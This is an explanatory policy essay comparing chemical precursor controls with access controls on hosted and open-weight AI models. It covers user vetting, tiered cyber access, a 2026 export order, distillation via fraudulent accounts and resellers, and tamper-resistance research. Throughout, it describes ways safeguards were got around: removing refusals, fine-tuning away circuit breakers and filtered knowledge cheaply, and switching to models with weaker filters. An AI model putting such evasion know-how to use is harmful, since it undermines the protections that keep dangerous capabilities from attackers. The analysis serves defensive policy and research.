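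American researchers may eventually learn more from these local laws than from the European bans. Because the laws start on different dates, researchers can compare hospital visits and deaths between states, as they did with limits on cold medicine. They would need to count visits by where patients live and include online sales, or they could mistake buyers switching sellers for a fall in use.

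## Hosted AI models: vetting users and limiting access

A shop that sells nitrous oxide has to guess what its customers will do with the gas, and it rarely finds out whether it guessed right. The developer of a hosted AI model has more control because the model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can vet customers before giving them access, monitor what they do with the model and stop serving them.

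### What the developer controls

Most people use a hosted model through a website or an app. Businesses usually connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), with a secret key that identifies the customer's account. Most controls a developer can apply have a counterpart in chemicals or food.

| Control | What the developer does | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
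| Accounts and identity checks | Asks who the customer is and, for some models, what the work is for | A distributor's checks on a buyer of explosives precursors |
| Terms of use | Forbids certain uses, and often resale | Directions on a food additive's label; an end-use certificate |
| Filters on requests | Blocks a request or passes it to a weaker model | A seller's refusal of a suspicious order |
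| Screening of fine-tuning jobs | Inspects the customer's training data and tests the altered model | A closer look at an unusual order |
| Logs | Keeps requests and answers for a set time | Sales records and food traceability |
| Suspension | Closes the account | None, since a chemical supplier can't switch off what it has delivered |

A developer can learn more from its logs than a chemical distributor can from its records, which stop at the sale. But some business customers have "zero data retention", meaning the developer does not keep their requests and answers, and others reach the model through another company's cloud platform. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that such customers may get only limited access to its most permissive models, because OpenAI can see less about who is using the models and why.

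Screening fine-tuning jobs has limits too, as researchers demonstrated when they covertly fine-tuned GPT-4.

AI providers can use filters to screen requests and identity checks to screen users. In computer security neither is enough alone, because a program's owner and someone planning to break into it can make the same request to find its flaws. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave customers who passed stricter checks access to a model with looser filters.

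A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its newest models through the API. Forrester expected developers to need photo identification from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not each individual user. A chemical distributor does much the same when it checks a workshop's representative but not everyone who will handle the delivery.

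### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so effective at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

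On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

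Anthropic acknowledged that this would only gain time. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The partners used the delay to look for serious flaws and had found more than 10,000 by June. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. The number of flaws fixed would therefore be a better measure of what the delay achieved than the number found.

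The programme was also very small compared with the need. By June it had admitted about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Later that month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. This model had similar ability, with filters that limited its use in risky fields. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. By November the current versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. Vetted customers therefore get the same model with fewer restrictions. Security teams apply through one verification programme and life scientists through another, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

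### OpenAI's tiers of access

OpenAI chose to admit far more people. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity and get a model that refused fewer security requests. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, to those who passed further checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations then getting access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to grant access using objective criteria such as know-your-customer checks.

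By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request to write a program that exploits a published software flaw. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the program but declined a second request to run it against a live internet address. The most permissive version prepared the attack and tested it on a practice server. The request included no proof that the user was allowed to test that address, so at the highest level much of the protection depends on vetting the customer properly.

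The programme is now called Daybreak, with a Blue tier and a more permissive Red one. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. A physical key makes it harder for a thief to use a vetted person's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a related case in which criminals used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack others.

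Organisations must also accept terms that resemble an end-use certificate. They declare what they want the model for, promise that their answers are true and agree to use it only for approved defensive work. Under OpenAI's published terms, they may not share their credentials or resell access without permission, and they must report suspected misuse at once. A customer who breaks the terms may have to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party makes a claim.

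Here the buyer vouches for itself, which is a weaker check than having a government vouch for the buyer, as happens when a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. But OpenAI can usually monitor how a customer uses the model and can suspend access at any time, whereas a British exporter cannot monitor how a foreign factory uses its chemical.

### The export-control order of June 2026

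On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. An internet address may suggest a user's location, but it doesn't show their nationality. Exporters of thiodiglycol in the 1980s at least knew which port their shipments were going to. Because Anthropic had never collected its users' nationalities, a rule based on nationality became, in practice, a ban on all customers, including the Americans it was not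 meant to restrict.

The reason for the order is still disputed. Another company's report of a way around the safeguards had alarmed officials. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern. The government did not publish its letter, so outsiders could not check either account.

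In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

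### Legal doubts about exporting an answer

Export law already covers software and technical data as well as goods, so it can apply to AI. But it assumes that a known sender passes an identifiable item to a known recipient. Hoefer asks whether, with a hosted model, the export is the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a blueprint for a missile part is controlled technical data whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four American developers with plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, although nobody built the items to check whether it was correct.

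Giving such an answer to a user abroad is an export, and the article concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that built and hosts the model, because it decides who has access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be responsible even if the user tricked the model.

A company would find that duty almost impossible to meet in full. An expert may need hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Public information is usually exempt, but a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. Blocking every answer that might be controlled would severely limit the model's use in ordinary engineering. The article therefore recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest.

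Governments also have to decide when a capability is worth controlling. They could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something not available elsewhere, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic relied on the narrower test when it defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could do the same things. Hoefer sees merit in both tests. Controlling what everyone can already get is expensive and achieves little, as it would with chlorine. But governments that wait for proof that a capability is new may act only after it has spread. Hoefer expects agencies to favour the broader test because it is easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

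### Distillation through false accounts

The largest known leaks from hosted models involve distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about competitors who distil a developer's models without permission.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. In a letter to senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting a further 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's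 September report named seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, but no count |
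| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named, but no count |

The operators gained access with false identities, stolen credentials and accounts supplied by resellers. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a shell company, with no visible link to itself, that resold access to American models and probably collected the conversations for training. Front companies also appeared in the chemical cases, where Aum Shinrikyo's gave suppliers a plausible customer to record. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

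In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of about 56 each. An ordinary customer could easily send that many, so checking accounts one at a time would miss much of this activity. American pharmacies had the same problem when people worked in groups, each buying the legal limit of cold medicine.

A hosted developer can look across all its accounts, whereas a single pharmacy could not see what its customers bought elsewhere. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. It detected MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when it banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. Some accounts in these networks also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If several companies depend on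 the same resellers, acting against the resellers might do more than banning further accounts, much as closing two wholesalers did more to disrupt methamphetamine supply than limits on shops did. That would depend on how easily new resellers could replace them.

### How far to trust the accusations

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on them. But Anthropic has good evidence of what happened on its own service. In the February cases, for example, details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Exchange counts, however, only measure how much a company collected, not how much its models improved.

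In September the US government made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies (StepFun and five that are also on Anthropic's list) and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

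Their advisory contains at least one error in its dates. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The error does not make the accusation false, but it is a reason for caution about the details. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

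The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that none of the first three had responded, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by late June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who argues that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Fortune (2026) also questioned where theft ends and standard practice begins. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

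Using a false identity to get around a ban is easier to condemn than distillation itself, and it matters more for judging access controls. If Anthropic's counts are even roughly right, companies it had excluded used its models on a very large scale.

### Where the controls held

The tightest control, limiting access to vetted customers, has the best record. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The models had at most a few hundred customers, so an impostor would have been easier to notice than among millions. But they had been available for only a few months, and the companies that wanted to distil Claude had easier targets.

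One of them did switch to such targets. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because the filters spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because its employees considered their safeguards weaker. This substitution happened while Zhipu was preparing GLM-5.3, the model from which Abliteration later stripped the refusals. Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from this campaign, but the case shows how a control on hosted access can fail to contain a capability once a competitor copies part of it into an open-weight model.

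Fable's filters may not have protected its general abilities either. The US agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's research found that distilling a strong model's reasoning can help another model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. A filter that blocks dangerous topics would let most of those exchanges through.

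In a more encouraging example from biology, filters limited what a researcher could get from Claude, though they did not keep the researcher out. In May 2026 Anthropic found the researcher, who was outside the United States in a region where it does not offer Claude, using it to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had used only two of Anthropic's weaker models, because filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical.

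Filters worked less well on research with both medical and harmful uses. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mainly for treatments, and the filters let most of this through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Another user drafted a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour, through a reseller that served more than a dozen customers. Anthropic concludes that it can offer advanced biological capabilities safely only to vetted users. Vetting would help with anonymous customers, but less with a malicious scientist who had real credentials, just as Breivik had a real farm.

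### Who bears the cost

Lawful users give up some privacy under these controls. Trusted Access required individuals to submit a photo of a government identity document, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026). The 30-day logs may contain trade secrets or unpublished research. Anthropic's report on misuse describes the contents of scientists' grant applications and progress reports, and points out that providers can now see research activity that governments cannot. That may help catch a weapons programme, but it also lets a private company see the work of many honest laboratories. Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity by institutions linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

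Anthropic is developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's own infrastructure and monitor it there automatically. This could reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring for large customers, if they can run it.

The checks also exclude people for reasons that have little to do with danger. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI may let an applicant who fails verification try again, but its support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks. OpenAI once removed access from some Blue users after correcting an error in its verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. An EU authority that licenses someone to buy explosives precursors must consider factors set out in law, whereas OpenAI's terms for organisations let it suspend access at its "sole discretion". Despite the promise of objective criteria, Willison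 points out that applicants for the best tools at first still had to fill in a separate form.

Some countermeasures could harm customers without their knowledge. The US agencies advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copied material is less useful. This is similar to denaturing alcohol. Someone who trains a model on the altered answers may get a worse model, but an honest customer mistaken for a copier would also receive them and might rely on them.

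Governments could take some of these decisions away from companies, but the June order was not much of an example of how to do so. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Hoefer points out that a federal centre already tests leading models before release. But no published standard links its test results to particular restrictions, so developers cannot know in advance what would lead the government to restrict their models.

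## Open-weight AI models: removing capabilities before release

Anthropic could comply with the June order because Fable 5 ran only on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model could not have complied, because it has no user accounts to close, no usage logs to check and no way to recall copies of the weights. It can release the model with a filter for harmful answers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can trivially disable the filter.

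The developer must decide before release what the model contains, whether to publish it and what licence to attach. After that, only the law can restrain someone who modifies the model.

### Three kinds of built-in safeguard

| Approach | What it changes in the model | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds to a dangerous request | The knowledge needed to answer it |
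| Training to resist tampering | How much further training it takes to bring a dangerous ability back | Often much of the underlying knowledge |
| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | The ability to learn the missing material later |

Refusal training is the easiest safeguard to undo. OpenAI researchers reduced the refusal rate of gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025, to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities.

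Developers add resistance to tampering after the main training. One technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Other techniques simulate attacks so that the model learns to withstand them.

These defences have done badly in independent tests. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of each. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama with added defences. The researchers scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under the attack that damaged it most.

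According to a review that Hossain and colleagues also cite, inventors of these defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each step being one small update to the weights. Outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred. Inventors probably try fewer attacks on their own work than an outsider would.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

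Removing a model's refusals will not reveal something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They aimed to keep out knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, and measured their success with questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

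The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so the filter removed only about 5% of that stage's documents. The review used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

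The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on the biological questions, where they scored no better than chance in one format. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing post-training defences.

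Fine-tuning on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. This matters because many downstream developers weaken safeguards without meaning to.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, the closest parallel here to denaturing alcohol. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

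A filtered model can still use information supplied with a question, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model would add little. This argument is weaker for a more capable model, which might combine many passages or explain them to a beginner.

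The researchers also suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small share of training documents. It does not reliably prevent general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. In other studies, models trained on data filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

### How long filtering lasts

Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text.

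The text may be harder to get than the computing power. One research collection of fairly harmless material on dangerous subjects and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Assembling hazardous material would require rarer expertise. But only one person has to do it, because that person can then share the altered model, much as one chemist could purify alcohol for thousands of drinkers.

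Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on other tasks. The effect was larger in larger models.

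Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance. At the researchers' prices, this cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost rose in proportion to size, retraining a model 100 times larger than the second would cost less than $10,000. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so obtaining it would add little to these costs. These results measure the recovery of a scientific ability, though, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the resulting risk of harm.

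Other work in 2026 made filtering more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. Performance in biology fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

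Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with periodic training that pushed the model away from medical text. At about one billion parameters, restoring the model's grasp of medical text took about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as much, but an attacker would still need only about a hundredth of a percent of the original training, which used roughly 20 billion tokens.

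The *Deep Ignorance* result is also in some doubt. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered model's measured advantage could disappear or even reverse under different test conditions. Their attacks lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they do not settle how the models would compare over 10,000 steps.

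Filtering is still the most promising of the three approaches. It probably stops people who lack the skill or the data to retrain a model, and delays those who have both. But honest users also lose capabilities. A virologist who downloads a filtered model loses its help with viruses, much as people with colds lost a decongestant that worked. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could reduce this loss. The developer trains the model to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of it, then deletes that part from the public version but keeps it in a version for trusted users.

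### OpenAI's worst-case test

Since a release is irreversible, a developer has to judge beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Most developers had tested only whether the unmodified model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it could do after someone altered it. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to assess what gpt-oss could do after being altered.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two tests for the release. The first is whether hostile fine-tuning could bring the larger model to what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

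In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They removed the larger model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, its average score was about the same as o3's and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1's.

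The hacking version did worse than o3 on every test. No model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's safety advisers agreed that the model did not reach the High threshold, and the company published it.

The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over the rival models because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. But the researchers had limited specialist training data and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might have achieved more with gpt-oss. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Even so, testing an altered model is a clear improvement on testing only the released one.

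The study contains a discouraging result for mild filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without such a cut. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger effect, possibly because they removed nearly everything their filter flagged.

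Hacking skills may be even harder to filter out. Extra training on hacking puzzles improved gpt-oss only slightly, and most of its failures involved general skills such as managing time and using tools. Removing enough training material to prevent a model from learning those skills would also ruin it for ordinary programming.

### How far open-weight models trail

OpenAI's verdict applied to one model in August 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since. In July 2026, the American government's standards agency published an evaluation of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 (NIST, 2026). Once someone directed it and gave it initial access, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. It completed one simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately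 built with a way in, so a real network would usually be harder to attack.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that leading open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones in general ability. By May 2026, its estimate was four months.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking. UK AISI found in July 2026 that they were four to seven months behind on a set of hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, is six to seven months. The best open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, and Abliteration has already removed its refusals.

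Open models may lag further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results probably better predict how it will do on unfamiliar work.

On any of these estimates, a developer that keeps its model closed and withholds a dangerous ability delays the spread of that ability by less than a year. Distillation may shorten the delay. A few months can still help if defenders use them to fix software, as Anthropic's partners did, but they help much less against a biological threat that would take years to prepare for.

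### The case for openness

Open weights have large benefits. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt the models to their needs and collaborate more easily. O'Brien and colleagues add that openness helps research and makes power less concentrated. Much of the safety research described above depended on openness, because outsiders could not have tested these defences without the weights.

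People who run a model on their own computers also have more privacy than users of hosted models, because no company stores their requests. Nor can a supplier or a government cut them off. The June order left every Fable 5 customer without the model, whereas someone with a downloaded model would have kept it. Criminals benefit from this independence as much as honest laboratories do.

Supporters of open release often argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger its release adds beyond what is already available. If people can already download three comparable models, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of a better tool. OpenAI's second test for gpt-oss followed this reasoning. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, and it excludes the danger from information that anyone could find in a library.

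Wallace and colleagues themselves give the main reply, which is that a series of releases can each add very little and together make a dangerous ability widely available. In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, and the best open model scores 60. If each new release scores two points more than the last, the tenth reaches 80. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

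The estimated risk of releasing an open-weight model also depends on which model the developer compares it with. Comparing it with a closed model treats the closed model's abilities as already available to attackers. Some of them are, because users find ways around safeguards. But the closed model's developer can vet customers, ban accounts and fix weaknesses, so an open model with the same score is more useful to attackers. Comparing a new open model with existing open ones avoids this problem, but the baseline rises with every release.

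### Licences

A developer can use a licence to forbid uses that it cannot prevent once others have the model's weights. Epoch AI's database classifies the weights of Google's Gemma 4 as restricted-use and those of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military and some other uses, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta said that this broke its terms.

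Developers have sometimes enforced their rights over weights. Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it about a week later. Meta sent takedown notices to websites distributing it, but copies kept circulating. Licences work better against established companies than against anonymous users, because companies have assets to lose and customers who may ask questions.

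The EU's AI Act also gives developers a reason to put few conditions in their licences. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the Act can exempt free and open-source models from some duties if their licences allow access, use, modification and distribution without commercial restrictions. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

### The European threshold for modifiers

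Unlike a licence, which binds only people who accept it, a law can apply to anyone within its territory. But the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, which is far more than removing safeguards requires.

Take gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or basic calculations, so a third is about 1.6 × 10²⁴. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. Suppose that someone trains all of the model's roughly 117 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their heaviest attack:

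6 × 117 billion × 305 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations

The modifier would be below the threshold by a factor of more than 7,000. This estimate overstates the computing power needed, because gpt-oss uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Removing refusals without teaching the model anything new would also usually take far less training.

At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, modifying gpt-oss-120b enough to reach the threshold for becoming a provider would cost about $5 million. Someone could therefore spend $1 million making the model better at designing weapons and still not become a provider.

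If the modifier does not know how much computing power the original training used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The second figure is about one-fiftieth of the threshold for gpt-oss-120b, but the modification in the example would still use about 150 times less computing power than this lower threshold.

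The Commission might still have some room to act. The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, so officials could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing power it takes. The Commission's FAQ makes that reading harder to defend, because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and gives the one-third threshold as the specific test. It also says that those who significantly modify a model only have to document the modification.

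## What the cases share and where an AI model differs from a chemical

The Commission's compute threshold doesn't cover people who remove safeguards, but people also found ways around nearly all the chemical controls. Most of those workarounds have a counterpart in AI.

| Control point | Kind of control | Main leak | How long the effect lasted | AI counterpart of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of weapons precursors | Licences and end-use certificates | Front companies and indirect shipping | Unmeasured; Iraq began making its own | False accounts and shell resellers |
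| Wholesalers of methamphetamine precursors | Closure of two companies in 1995 | New suppliers | Four months for price, about 18 for use | New resellers in place of banned ones |
| Pharmacies | Purchase limits and identity checks | Group buying and Mexican supply | Fewer laboratories for a time; little effect on use | Many accounts with ordinary-looking traffic |
| Sellers of drug precursors in Europe | Scheduling one chemical at a time | Designer precursors | Until producers switched, often a few years | A switch to an alternative model |
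| Sellers of permanganate for cocaine | Regulation of one chemical, then of its substitute | The substitute, until the rule covered it | One to two years, then possibly five or more | A similar model that the rule omits |
| Chinese fentanyl makers | Control of the whole drug class in 2019 | Displacement to Mexico | Direct shipments almost stopped; deaths kept rising until 2023 | Release by a developer in another country |
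| Sellers of explosives precursors | Buyer checks and reports | A buyer with a genuine business | Unmeasured | A malicious employee of a genuine laboratory |
| Makers of OxyContin and industrial alcohol | Reformulation | Reversal, or a switch to heroin | The obstacle remained, without a clear fall in deaths | Removed safeguards, or a model without any |
| Suppliers of food additives | Approval before use | Self-approval and adulteration | Decades, among companies that want to comply | A developer that judges its own model safe |
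| Sellers of nitrous oxide | Bans on recreational supply | Diversion from catering | Too early to tell | A vetted customer who lends out an account |

The durations are only roughly comparable, because researchers measured prices in one case and hospital admissions or seizures in another.

### Five conditions for success

Controls were most effective when supply depended on a few companies. In the review of drug-chemical measures, half of the wholesale measures worked, compared with 7 of 25 retail ones. The supply of hosted models is also fairly concentrated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten American firms that develop the most advanced systems. The best open-weight models also come from a few developers, but that helps only until release, because anyone who downloads the weights can then supply them to others.

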